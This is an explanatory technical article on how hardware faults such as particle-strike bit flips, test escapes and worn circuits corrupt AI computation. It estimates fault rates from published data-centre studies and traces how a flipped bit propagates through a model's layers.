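# Hardware faults in AI systems: how they corrupt computation, sensor data and outputs, and how reliable the hardware must be

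## Hardware faults and how they reach an AI system

AI models run on physical circuits, which sometimes produce a wrong number. For example, a warehouse robot that steers by camera runs a very large number of multiplications on each image to produce a command for its motors. If a hardware fault changes a single binary digit in one of the results from 0 to 1, the program can continue with the wrong number without reporting an error. The robot might then fail to brake for a person in its path.

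Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A *fault* is a physical defect or disturbance, such as a defect in a chip's multiplier circuit. An *error* is the wrong internal value that the fault produces, such as a wrong product. A *failure* is wrong behaviour of the system, such as a robot that keeps driving when it should stop. These terms come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines them more generally to cover software bugs and attacks as well. The paper adds that a fault can lie dormant for a long time, until some input uses the bad circuit and an error appears. It also treats a component's failure as a fault in the larger system that contains it.

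### What goes wrong in a chip

A *transient* fault happens once and leaves no damage. A *permanent* fault is always present. An *intermittent* fault recurs only under certain conditions, such as when the chip is hot. *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter on machine learning systems, uses the same three categories. Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more broadly, for both transient physical faults and design mistakes that nobody can reproduce at will, so older texts may use the word in that sense.

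Particle strikes are the standard example of a transient fault. Traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging give off alpha particles, and cosmic rays hitting the atmosphere send showers of neutrons to the ground. A neutron carries no charge, but when it reacts with an atomic nucleus in the chip, it can throw out charged fragments that disturb the small charge a memory cell uses to hold a 0 or a 1. If the disturbance is large enough, the cell changes state, which is called a *bit flip*. Engineers call this a soft error because the cell is undamaged and works normally once the program writes a new value to it. In an arithmetic circuit, the same strike makes a pulse that may last a fraction of a nanosecond and does harm only if a storage element captures it.

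Around the early 2010s, engineers regarded radiation, varying supply voltage and ageing circuits as the main causes of hardware errors. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report from Google's data centres that *test escapes*, chips with manufacturing defects that the factory's tests miss, have become another major cause. The tests run at particular voltages, frequencies and temperatures, and manufacturers often regard more than several minutes per chip as impractical. They can therefore miss a defect that causes errors only when the chip processes an unusual input at an untested temperature. Some of these chips produce errors from the first day, while others have a flaw that worsens with use, which the industry calls early-life failure.

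A chip that passes its tests can start computing wrongly months later, and researchers disagree about whether ageing is the cause. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 graphics processors (GPUs) that had computed wrongly in the training clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Stress tests before deployment had exposed only a quarter of the cases, and 40% surfaced around a year after installation. They infer from this timing that the cause is cumulative wear rather than manufacturing defects, and they cite a vendor's analysis that heavy computation gradually shifts the electrical resistance of arithmetic circuits. Mitra and colleagues instead blame defects that worsen in the field. They do not expect end-of-life ageing to be the cause, because Google's chips usually go bad long before the end of their expected lifetimes. The timing alone cannot settle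 the question, because a growing defect and wear in a sound circuit would both appear months after installation. The ByteDance sample is also small, at 23 GPUs from one company.

Timing can also cause faults. Signals must cross a processor's circuits and settle before each clock tick. Designers leave some slack because transistors switch more slowly when the supply voltage dips. When the slack runs out, the storage element at the end of the path captures an old or half-settled value. A slightly defective or worn path starts with less slack than its neighbours. This probably partly explains why, as Meta (2025) reports from its own data centres, errors of this kind depend on the device's voltage, frequency, temperature and age, and on the data it is processing.

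The remaining cause is interference, which can come from neighbouring wires on a chip or from outside electromagnetic noise. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) lists both alongside short circuits, broken conductor paths, drifting clocks, and inputs or outputs stuck at one value.

### Would a second copy have gone wrong too?

Steimers and Schneider, of the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, use a classification from safety standards that divides hardware-related failures into random, common cause and systematic ones. A *random* failure affects an individual component at an unpredictable time. A *common cause* failure affects several components through one event, such as overheating or a burst of electromagnetic noise. A *systematic* failure comes from a mistake in design, production or installation, and every copy made in the same way has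 it.

Some of Steimers and Schneider's examples of systematic faults are specific to AI. Developers usually train a model on large machines and then move its learned parameters to a small controller inside a vehicle or a tool. The training software is often written around Python while the controller's program is in C, and the two may lay out memory differently. For common cause failures, Steimers and Schneider see no difference between AI hardware and other hardware, although they point out that the power a calculation draws can vary with the data.

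This scheme classifies failures and the earlier one classifies faults, but the two are compatible because a memory cell's failure is a fault in the robot. Duration and origin are separate properties, and any event has both.

| Event | Duration | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A neutron flips one bit in one memory cell | Transient | Random |
| One worn multiplier gives wrong products when hot | Intermittent | Random |
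| Two memory cells short together | Permanent | Random |
| A voltage dip upsets two processors on the same supply | Transient | Common cause |
| A design mistake makes every chip of one type miscalculate certain inputs | Permanent | Systematic |

Whether duplication helps depends on the origin of the fault. A designer can run the same calculation on two identical processors and compare the answers, but Avižienis and colleagues note that this assumes hardware components fail independently. The comparison catches a worn multiplier but misses a design mistake, because both processors then give the same wrong answer.

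Test escapes are hard to classify under this scheme. Each defect occurs in a single chip, as a random fault would, but a test that misses one kind of defect misses it in every chip it checks. Two processors from the same batch may therefore be less independent than the designer assumes.

### The numbers and the circuits that handle them

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, the *activations*, multiplies them by stored numbers, the *weights*, and adds up the products. For one output the sum is

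y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the w's are weights and the x's are activations. A layer computes many such sums at once, and that operation is matrix multiplication. A simple non-linear function then adjusts each sum before the next layer uses it. *Tensor* is the general word for any of these arrays of numbers. The robot keeps its weights from one image to the next and computes its activations afresh each time. A flipped bit in a stored weight therefore enters the calculation for every image until something rewrites the weight, whereas a flipped activation normally disappears along with the image it came from.

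The weights come from *training*. The training program runs examples through the model, measures how wrong the outputs are, calculates the direction and size of a useful change to each weight (the *gradient*), adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process. *Inference* is the use of the finished model, as in the robot. Steimers and Schneider count the hardware of both phases as relevant to safety, even though the phases usually run on different machines. An error during training can persist in the weights and be copied with them to every device that receives them. It can also spread between accelerators during training. Meta describes how accelerators that train one model in step exchange their gradients, so that all of them use a corrupted value as if it were correct.

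Most of this arithmetic runs on *accelerators*, chips built or adapted for AI models. The most common is the GPU, which contains many multiprocessors, each with several arithmetic cores and its own small, fast memory, the L1 cache. The multiprocessors share an L2 cache, and most of the weights sit in larger memory outside the processor. Steimers and Schneider note that the L1 caches are not coherent, so the hardware does not keep their copies of the same data in agreement. This makes a GPU's memory harder to check than an ordinary processor's. They also expect worse consequences from a fault in the scheduler, the circuit that assigns work to the cores.

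Nvidia's GPUs do arithmetic in general-purpose CUDA cores and in Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices in one operation. Both handle several number formats. A floating-point number has one sign bit, a group of exponent bits that set its scale, and a group of fraction bits that set its digits. FP64 uses 64 bits, FP32 uses 32, and FP16 and BF16 use 16. INT8 is an 8-bit integer. The damage from a bit flip depends heavily on which bit it hits.

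The number format also determines which circuit performs a calculation, and a defect may affect one circuit but not its neighbour. Zheng and colleagues ran matrix multiplications in six formats on four of their defective GPUs. All four gave wrong results in FP32 or FP64 on the CUDA cores and correct results in FP16 and BF16 on the Tensor Cores. Two of them also failed in INT8 and in TF32, another Tensor Core format. The researchers suggest that high-precision circuits are larger and so have more places where a fault can occur. Four GPUs are too few to establish that high-precision circuits are generally more prone to faults, but they show that a GPU can pass a test in one format and miscalculate in another.

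### Masked, detected or silent

An error can end in one of three ways. It may be *masked*, disappearing before it affects the output. According to Avižienis and colleagues, this usually happens because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it, because the program never needs the value, or because redundancy in the system, deliberate or not, compensates for it. Whether an error counts as masked depends on which output one checks. If the flipped bit changes the robot's confidence that it sees a person from 0.97 to 0.96 and the robot still brakes, the error has reached the model's output but is masked at the motor command.

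The hardware or software may instead *detect* the error. Sometimes it can correct the value and continue. If it cannot, the result is a *detected unrecoverable error*, and the system stops the work to keep the wrong value from spreading further. A crash also shows immediately that something is wrong, even if no checking mechanism caught the error.

The third outcome is *silent data corruption* (SDC), which Mitra and colleagues define as a program ending normally, with no sign of an error, but producing outputs that differ from those of an error-free run. They note that large computer systems are often built on the assumption that a hardware error will stop the software immediately. The same defective chip may crash a program in one run and corrupt its output in another, because the chip's internal state and electrical conditions vary between runs.

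The most familiar defence is *error-correcting code* (ECC) memory. In a common arrangement, the memory controller stores 8 check bits, calculated from the data, with every 64 bits of data. When it reads the data back, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches shows which one, and the controller flips it back. If two have flipped, the controller detects the error but cannot correct it. Three or more flips may go undetected or lead to a false correction.

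Within its limits, ECC guarantees that the number read from memory is the number that was written, but it can't detect a number that was already wrong when it was written. Suppose a faulty multiplier computes 3 × 4 as 13, which in binary is 1101 instead of 1100. The memory controller calculates correct check bits for 13 and later returns 13 without detecting an error.

The ByteDance GPUs had ECC memory, but Zheng and colleagues found no relation between the ECC error counts and the wrong results. Clock frequencies, temperature limits and status registers also looked the same as on healthy hardware. A clean ECC log is therefore not evidence that the arithmetic is correct. The finding does not show that memory errors are harmless or rare in general, because these GPUs were included in the study for having computed wrongly. Mitra and colleagues mention that some arithmetic units contain parity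 and residue checks, but these circuits are separate from ECC, and a chip may not have them. Duplicating the whole calculation in hardware takes a lot of chip area and energy.

### Four routes into the system, and a claim to test

Steimers and Schneider name four ways in which a hardware fault can disrupt an AI system. It can disturb the *control flow*, the order in which the processor carries out instructions, so that a robot's program skips a layer or jumps to the wrong place. It can corrupt *memory*, such as a stored weight. It can corrupt the *data inputs*, as when a damaged camera sends an image with a stripe of black pixels to a model that is working correctly. It can also corrupt the *outputs*, as when the model produces a command to brake but the signal sent to the motors is wrong.

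The faulty multiplier doesn't clearly fit anywhere on the list, because the instructions run in the right order, the memory stores values correctly, and the camera and motor signal are sound. Steimers and Schneider mention soft errors in logic components, so the omission seems to be a matter of wording. A wrong product is best grouped with a wrong stored value, since both put a wrong number into a tensor and the calculation continues from there in the same way.

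Steimers and Schneider conclude that AI systems currently seem to need hardware as reliable as that used for conventional systems. Their caution is reasonable because the considerations they give point in opposite directions and they quantify neither. AI models typically need far more arithmetic and move far more data than conventional software, which may give a fault more chances to become a failure. However, some reports suggest that redundancy inside the models suppresses part of the effect of soft errors, though Steimers and Schneider consider the amount difficult to predict.

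Equal reliability could therefore be more than is necessary if models reliably absorb most errors, or too little if the volume of computation outweighs that tolerance. It also matters whether reliability is compared per chip or for the whole system. If a robot's AI needs ten chips where a conventional controller needs one, its chips could be just as reliable and the robot would still suffer about ten times as many faults.

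## Estimating how often faults occur

A robot with ten chips may suffer ten times as many faults as a robot with one, but estimating the actual number requires the fault rate of a single chip. Reliability engineers state such rates in *FIT*, where 1 FIT is one failure per billion device-hours. A million chips running for a thousand hours each add up to a billion device-hours. FIT counts failures of the component, which don't necessarily cause the robot to fail.

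### Building an estimate from component rates

The engineer first lists the components and the kinds of fault that matter in each. The engineer then takes a base rate for each kind of fault from the manufacturer's data, a reliability handbook or a test, and adjusts it for the conditions of use.

Altitude affects particle strikes, because the atmosphere absorbs neutrons on their way down. Denver, at about 1,600 metres, receives roughly four times the neutron flux of New York. Temperature matters mainly for faults that come from wear, and engineers often model its effect with the Arrhenius equation:

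factor = exp[(Eₐ / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here T₁ is the temperature at which the base rate holds, T₂ is the actual temperature (both in kelvin), k is Boltzmann's constant, and Eₐ is the activation energy of the physical process that causes the wear. At the commonly assumed activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip that runs at 85 °C instead of 55 °C wears out about eight times as fast. This factor does not apply to particle strikes.

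The following estimate is for a robot that steers by camera and works in a hot building at Denver's altitude. The base rates are invented to show the method.

| Fault | Parts × base rate | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle strike in the accelerator's logic | 1 × 50 FIT | × 4 for altitude | 200 FIT |
| Particle strike that flips more memory bits than ECC can correct | 8 × 5 FIT | × 4 for altitude | 160 FIT |
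| Permanent fault in the accelerator | 1 × 20 FIT | × 8 for temperature | 160 FIT |
| Permanent fault in the camera electronics | 2 × 30 FIT | none | 60 FIT |
| Total | | | 580 FIT |

The expected number of faults is the total rate multiplied by the number of robots and the hours each one runs. For 1,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year, this gives 580 × 1,000 × 4,000 / 10⁹, or about 2.3 faults a year across the fleet. A single robot has about a 0.23% chance of a fault in a year. Dividing a billion hours by 580 gives a mean time between faults of 1.7 million hours, or 197 years. This figure describes how rarely faults occur while the rate stays at 580 FIT, not how long a robot will last.

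The fault rate usually changes over time. Many kinds of hardware fail more often when new, less often in the middle of their service life, and more often again as they wear out, so a careful estimate uses a separate rate for each period. The rate also depends on how heavily the hardware is used, so the hours a chip spends idle are weak evidence of how often it will fail at full load.

Adding up the rows also assumes that the faults are random and independent, so a voltage dip that upsets several chips at once needs its own row. A design mistake is systematic and has no meaningful FIT rate, because how often it causes errors depends on how often the program supplies an input that triggers it.

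### Healthy chips and defective chips

Particle strikes can hit any chip, but a manufacturing defect belongs to one chip and may cause errors there again and again. If a share p of the chips is defective, the average error rate is

average rate = (1 − p) × healthy rate + p × defective rate

Suppose one chip in a thousand is defective and makes one error a day, while a healthy chip has an error rate of 100 FIT. The fleet then averages about 41,800 FIT, or one error per chip every 2.7 years. No individual chip has that error rate, because healthy chips average ten million hours between errors and defective ones average 24 hours.

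The average is good enough for predicting the total number of errors in a very large fleet, but it is misleading for a single robot, whose error rate depends mainly on whether it has one of the bad chips. The average also suggests the wrong remedy, because it hides how concentrated the errors are. In this example, removing the bad chips, one in a thousand, would eliminate over 99% of the errors, whereas replacing chips does not prevent errors caused by particle strikes.

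Data-centre operators have published several estimates of how many processors are defective. Hochschild and colleagues at Google found a few miscomputing cores per several thousand machines (*Cores that don't count*, 2021). Each machine contains many cores, so the share of defective cores is much smaller than that ratio. Dixit and colleagues at Meta found hundreds of faulty processors in tests on hundreds of thousands of machines (*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, 2021). Both figures give only an order of magnitude. Alibaba's engineers later reported a more precise rate of 361 defective processors per million, or about one in 2,800, from a fleet of more than a million processors.

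All three concern ordinary processors (CPUs) and count only the chips that the operators' tests exposed. Defects that the tests never triggered, or that developed after the test, are missing from the numerator. Defects that develop later matter because many of ByteDance's faulty GPUs began to miscompute only after months in service.

The often-repeated figure of one in a thousand comes from Meta, whose engineers wrote in 2025 that silent data corruption now occurs at about "one fault per thousand devices". They attribute this to the increased density of silicon in accelerators and contrast it with one fault per million devices for bit flips from soft errors. They give no time period for either figure. If the first is the share of devices with a defect, it is nearly three times Alibaba's share, which is plausible for denser chips. If it is a yearly rate, it equals 114 FIT, and if it is a daily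 rate, about 41,700 FIT. The first reading fits best because the engineers attribute these errors mostly to silicon defects in the same post. Any FIT calculation that uses the figure should state which reading it assumes.

### What GPUs report about themselves

A processor's own error log is a second source of evidence and covers a different group of faults. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) examined the logs of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Their main statistics cover 848 Nvidia A40 and A100 GPUs on 206 nodes (a node is one server with several GPUs) over 855 days from January 2022. They counted a message once if the same GPU repeated it within five seconds, which left 63,253 errors, or one per 67 node-hours. They also identified the users' jobs that encountered each type of error and counted how many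 of those jobs failed.

| Error | Times logged | Jobs that met it | Share of those jobs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontained memory error: the GPU could not confine an uncorrectable error to one program | 38,905 | 529 | 97% |
| Memory management unit (MMU) error: an invalid memory access, or a driver or hardware problem | 18,876 | 6,408 | 59% |
| NVLink error: a problem on the link between GPUs | 2,987 | 35 | 66% |
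| GPU system processor (GSP) error: the helper chip that manages the GPU stops responding | 2,136 | 36 | 100% |
| Failed communication with the power management unit | 128 | 59 | 97% |
| Row remapping: the GPU replaces a faulty memory row with a spare | 95 | 2 | 50% |
| Failed row remapping: no spare row is left | 35 | 8 | 100% |
| Double-bit memory error, which ECC detects but cannot correct | 32 | 10 | 90% |
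| GPU unreachable from the rest of the server | 31 | not given | not given |
| Contained memory error: the GPU stops the affected program | 28 | 3 | 100% |

Multiplying the first column by the last does not give the number of failed jobs. The GSP failed to respond 2,136 times, but only 36 jobs encountered this error, and all of them failed. Some of the errors may have occurred on idle GPUs, or several may have hit the same job. Some of the percentages are also based on very few jobs, such as the two that encountered a row remapping.

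Jobs survived about a third of NVLink errors. The link checks each packet and resends it if the check fails, and a job may not have been using the link when the error occurred.

Not every logged error is a hardware fault. Cui and colleagues attributed a job's failure to the GPU if a GPU error occurred in the 20 seconds before it, and 3,760 of the 4,322 failures they attributed to the GPU involved an MMU error. A bug in a user's program can also cause an MMU error by requesting an address that does not exist, so the MMU count is an upper limit on the hardware's contribution. One fault can also add to two rows, because 82% of the errors in communication with the power management unit led to an MMU error. The researchers justify counting errors rather than faults by arguing that an operator has to recover from each error, whatever its cause. That makes sense for running a data centre, but the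 total is likely to overstate the rate of physical faults.

Averages can also mislead badly, as on Delta, where only four GPUs ever had an uncontained memory error and one of them produced 99% of those errors. In one case the error continued for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it and so nobody reset the GPU. Cui and colleagues conclude that GPU memory is over 30 times more reliable than the other GPU hardware, with 26,093 node-hours between memory errors against 800 for the rest, but they leave out the uncontained errors. With those included, memory would go only about 108 node-hours between errors and would be the less reliable part. Excluding them is reasonable for describing a typical GPU, but an operator who has not yet found the bad GPU needs the lower figure. Leaving out the worst GPU for each type of error raised the overall average time between errors from 67 node-hours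 to 190.

The study has little evidence on the newer H100. Delta's 320 H100s had 112 errors since August 2024, with a mean of 4,114 hours between errors. Cui and colleagues think light use probably explains the long interval, since these GPUs were busy only about 20% of the time, compared with about 51% for the A100s. Of the 112 errors, 70 were of a type that Nvidia's manual does not describe in detail. The researchers do not report job-failure rates for the H100.

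Delta's logs contain no silent errors, and they also leave out single-bit memory errors, which ECC corrects without an entry.

### The Llama 3 calculation

Meta's training of Llama 3, a large language model, is the best-known public case from which one can calculate a rate of silent data corruption. *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*, a Tom's Hardware summary of Meta's paper, reports that the job stopped 466 times during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Of these stops, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected.

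The exposure is 16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours per day, or about 21.2 million GPU-hours. The 54 days contain 1,296 hours, so an unexpected interruption occurred about every 3.1 hours. That is one interruption per about 50,700 GPU-hours, or roughly 19,700 FIT.

Most of those interruptions were not silent errors, and many did not involve a failed GPU. Tom's Hardware lists 148 interruptions from GPU failures, including NVLink failures, and 72 from the GPUs' memory. Other causes included software bugs, network cables and network adapters. Meta later wrote that hardware failures caused over 66% of the interruptions, while Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, put the share above 70%. They also work at Meta, so the difference may come from what they counted as hardware.

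Silent data corruption accounted for 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions, according to Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, a study by researchers from Nvidia and two universities. That is six events, which gives

6 / 21.2 million GPU-hours = 283 FIT per GPU

or one event in about 3.5 million GPU-hours. Six is a small number. Even if the events were independent, the usual 95% range for a count of six would run from about 2.2 to 13.1 events, which corresponds to a rate between roughly 104 and 615 FIT. If one defective GPU caused several of the six, the uncertainty is larger still.

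The bigger problem is that the count includes only silent errors that were eventually detected. Each one interrupted training, and someone then traced the interruption to a wrong calculation. The count leaves out any corruption that changed the weights slightly without stopping the job, and any that engineers blamed on a software bug. If only one silent error in ten was detected, the true rate would be about 2,830 FIT. Nobody outside Meta can calculate that fraction from the published counts, and Meta may not know it either. Unless some of the six attributions were mistaken, 283 FIT is best read as a minimum for that run.

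The rate is also an average over healthy and defective GPUs. If Alibaba's share of defective processors applied to Meta's 16,384 GPUs, about six would be defective. The match with the six events is probably a coincidence, because Alibaba tested CPUs, the six events may not have come from six different GPUs, and a defective GPU could corrupt many calculations without anyone noticing.

Google estimated that silent data corruption would affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two. This is similar to Llama 3's six events in 54 days, or one every nine days. But Google did not publish the number of chips, which is needed to calculate a rate per chip. One event every ten days would mean about 254 FIT in a cluster of 16,384 chips and about 83 FIT in a cluster of 50,000. The Gemini figure supports the view that such events are routine in large training runs, but it cannot confirm the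 estimate of 283 FIT.

### Interruptions in a larger cluster

More recent figures come from Prometheus, Meta's cluster in Ohio, which has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Prometheus* that the cluster averaged about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions while training Muse Wonder, Meta's new frontier model. Later changes, including firmware fixes, raised this to more than 54,000. The figure therefore depends partly on firmware and does not measure the failure rate of the silicon alone.

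Per GPU, the result is close to Llama 3's 50,700 hours, but larger clusters still stop more often. At the improved figure of 47,000 GPU-hours, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes if any single problem could interrupt all of it. At the planned size of about a million GPUs, it would stop about every three minutes. Operators therefore try to limit how much of the job each problem affects.

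ServerNews, a Russian technology site that relays The Register's account of Meta's post, gives different numbers. It reports that the first phase of Prometheus had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 accelerators, and about 11 a day one year later. The target is two a day, or 100,000 GPU-hours between interruptions.

| What the count covers | GPU-hours per event | FIT per GPU |
|---|---|---|
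| Prometheus interruptions, early in the first phase | 192 | 5.2 million |
| Prometheus interruptions, a year later | 17,500 | 57,300 |
| Interruptions while training Muse Wonder | 47,000 | 21,300 |
| Prometheus interruptions after further fixes | 54,000 | 18,500 |
| Unexpected interruptions of Llama 3 | 50,700 | 19,700 |
| Llama 3 interruptions from GPU failures | 143,000 | 7,000 |
| Llama 3 interruptions traced to silent data corruption | 3.5 million | 283 |

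Eleven interruptions a day is inconsistent with one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, which would mean about four a day for 8,000 accelerators. The target figures agree with each other, so the conversion method is not the problem. The counts may cover different periods, different jobs or different definitions of an interruption. Until Meta explains the difference, a range of 17,500 to 54,000 GPU-hours is safer than any single value.

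ServerNews also reports that more than 11% of the accelerators in Prometheus have failed or are idle. Meta keeps eight accelerators in each group of 72 as spares to replace any that fail, and these spares alone account for 11.1%. The reported figure therefore mostly reflects spare capacity and is almost useless for estimating how many chips are broken.

None of the Prometheus figures measures silent errors. A cluster could cut its interruptions by 99% with better cables, firmware and spares and still have the same number of GPUs that multiply incorrectly. Turning off a check that stops the job would reduce interruptions but let more wrong results go undetected.

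### From a data centre to a car or a medical device

The rate of 283 FIT may not hold for a driving computer or a medical scanner, because almost every condition behind it is different there. Engineers who design these devices may have no comparable data of their own. If a million cars each had one accelerator and drove 400 hours a year, 283 FIT would mean about 113 silent errors a year across all the cars, but this estimate assumes that the same rate applies to cars.

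A data-centre GPU works in controlled air and runs for most of the day. A car's computer vibrates, repeatedly heats up and cools down, sometimes from a cold start on a winter morning, and may have to last 15 years. Repeated heating and cooling stresses electrical contacts, which Cui and colleagues mention as one reason a GPU can lose its connection to the server. But the car's chip runs for far fewer hours, may be smaller and use less power than an H100, and may be tested more thoroughly by its manufacturer. Some of these differences raise the fault rate and others lower it, so no single correction factor can account for them.

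Operating conditions vary even more between medical devices. A scanner in an air-conditioned hospital room may be in conditions similar to those of a data centre, but a portable device is not. Equipment near a high-energy radiotherapy machine may also receive neutrons from the treatment beam, which a correction for altitude would not account for.

Published fault rates also depend partly on maintenance, because large operators test their fleets and remove GPUs that malfunction. Most of Delta's double-bit errors and failed row remappings occurred during testing, before the system entered normal service. A similarly defective chip might stay in a car for years if nobody tests its arithmetic after the sale.

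Some of this evidence also applies to vehicles. Several companies have found chips in their fleets that pass the factory's tests but still miscompute, so a designer should not assume that all of a vehicle's chips are sound. If the defective share were the same as Alibaba's, about 361 of a million cars with one chip each would have a defective chip. That is a reasonable scenario for deciding whether to build in a check, but not an estimate for any particular automotive chip. The physics of particle strikes is also the same everywhere, although the rate depends on the chip's design and location.

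Measuring a low fault rate directly takes a very long time. If a fleet runs for a total of T hours without a fault, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/T. To show that the rate is below 10 FIT, they would need 300 million fault-free hours. A cluster the size of Llama 3's accumulates that many hours in about two years, but a test fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 400 hours a year, would need 750 years. Manufacturers therefore accelerate the faults, using particle beams for soft errors and heat and raised voltage for wear. Each test gives a rate only for the kind of fault it accelerates.

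## Tracing a wrong bit through a model's calculation

Many of the wrong values included in a hardware fault rate never change what a model does. The effect of an error depends on how much it changes a number and how later layers process that number. An engineer can trace both step by step during inference, when the weights are fixed.

### How far one flip moves a number

BF16, also called bfloat16, is a common format for model weights. It has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that form a whole number *E*, and seven fraction bits that form a whole number *F*. An ordinary value is

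value = (−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

For 0.5, the sign bit is 0, E is 126 and F is 0, so the stored pattern is 0 01111110 0000000. The effect of flipping a single bit depends greatly on its position.

| Flipped bit | Change in the pattern | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | s goes from 0 to 1 | −0.5 |
| Top fraction bit | F goes from 0 to 64 | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | E goes from 126 to 127 | 1.0 |
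| Second-highest exponent bit | E goes from 126 to 62 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Top exponent bit | E goes from 126 to 254 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The exponent results follow a simple rule. Number the exponent bits from j = 0 (the lowest) to j = 7 (the top). Bit j contributes 2^j to E, so changing it from 0 to 1 adds 2^j to E and leaves the sign and fraction alone. The ratio of the new value to the old one is then

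2^(E + 2^j − 127) / 2^(E − 127) = 2^(2^j)

Changing the bit from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor, which is 2 for the lowest exponent bit and 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, for the top one. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule for BF16 and restricts it to cases where both values are finite. The restriction matters because an exponent of all ones stands for infinity or "not a number" (NaN). For example, the value 1.0 has E = 127, so flipping its top exponent bit gives infinity. The rule also fails when E is 0, which the format reserves for zero and extremely small numbers.

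Every BF16 value smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit. Trained weights are nearly always much smaller than 2, so flipping that bit almost always makes the weight enormous. For a weight of 0.5, it is the only one of the 16 possible bit flips that changes the value by more than 1. Six of the other seven exponent flips move the value towards zero, which may barely change the output of a layer with thousands of weights.

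FP16 has only five exponent bits, so flipping the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies a value by 65,536, turning 0.5 into 32,768. FP32 has as many exponent bits as BF16, so a flip can cause an equally large error, but a random flip is half as likely to hit the top exponent bit because FP32 has 32 bits rather than 16.

An 8-bit integer has no exponent. It stores a whole number from −128 to 127, which the program multiplies by a scale factor. The top bit is worth 128, so a single flip can't change the stored number by more than that. With a scale of 1/127, the integer 64 represents about 0.5, and flipping its top bit gives −64, or about −0.5. This limit doesn't apply to the scale factor, which is usually a floating-point number that many weights share. A flip in its top exponent bit would enlarge all of those weights at once.

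### From one weight to a whole tensor

A language model splits its prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a row of numbers. A layer multiplies this table of activations by its table of weights. Output j for token i is

y_ij = x_i1 w_1j + x_i2 w_2j + … + x_in w_nj

Suppose a bit flip changes the weight w_kj by δ. Every token uses this weight for its output j, so y_ij changes by x_ik × δ for every i, and the whole column j is wrong. Every row now contains one wrong value. Each output of the next layer is computed from a complete row, so after two layers the error may have reached every number in the tensor.

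The formula also shows that the wrong weight contributes nothing for a token whose activation x_ik is zero. The exception is a weight that has become infinite, because zero times infinity gives NaN.

A one-time arithmetic error spreads less. If the circuit miscomputes a single y_ij, the next layer spreads the error along row i, which belongs to one token. The other rows stay correct until the model reaches an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens.

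Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced both patterns in a language model in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, a study with more than 13 million injected errors. They flipped the top bit of one weight in the tenth block of layers, which filled a column, and then the entire output of the next layer, with very large values. When they flipped the same bit in one computed value instead, the error filled one row and a normalisation layer then suppressed it.

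Reuse has the same effect in image networks, which apply each small set of weights at many positions in the image. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes errors in an accelerator's arithmetic path, where a wrong value is read once, from errors in its buffers, where a wrong value may be read many times. In the accelerator design studied, some of the buffers that hold data for reuse could raise the chip's overall failure rate more than a hundredfold.

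### How later layers shrink or spread the error

Many image networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns an error of −10³⁸ into 0 but passes +10³⁸ unchanged. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small area of the image, so it also usually discards a wrongly low value in favour of a correct neighbour but always keeps an enormous positive one.

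Normalisation rescales numbers to a standard size. In many language models it divides each token's row by the row's root mean square. If an error raises one value to a million in a row of 4,096 values near 1, the root mean square becomes about 15,600. Normalisation then shrinks the wrong value to 64 and the others to about 0.00006, which limits the error but also nearly erases the correct information in that row. With values around 10³⁸ the squares overflow, and a common implementation then turns the whole row into zeros. The model may still produce a good output if it loses the row for one token in the middle of a long prompt, but it is less likely to if it loses the row from which it is about to predict the next token.

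Softmax converts a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

share_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

Attention layers use these shares to set how much each token takes from the others. They compute the scores from two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, and use the shares to weight a third set, the values. One wrong but finite score can at worst give a token all of the attention or none of it. In two small language models, Xia and colleagues found that softmax and the addition after it made errors in the queries and keys much smaller, while errors in the values and in the layers after attention remained visible as abnormally large numbers. But a small error can still direct the model's attention to the wrong tokens, and in their training experiments, errors in the queries and keys did the most lasting damage.

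The addition after the softmax is a *residual connection*, which adds a layer's input to its output. It carries a clean copy of the input around a damaged layer, which dilutes a moderate error. Once an error is in the sum, though, the same connection carries it to every later layer.

An early error therefore passes through more layers that can suppress it. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in three language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights. One of them, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, has 32 blocks and answers 85.2% of a set of school science questions correctly without faults. Arithmetic errors in any of the first 29 blocks lowered its accuracy to between 81.3% and 82.2%, and errors in the last three lowered it to about 80.3%. The difference between early and late blocks is small but appeared in all three models.

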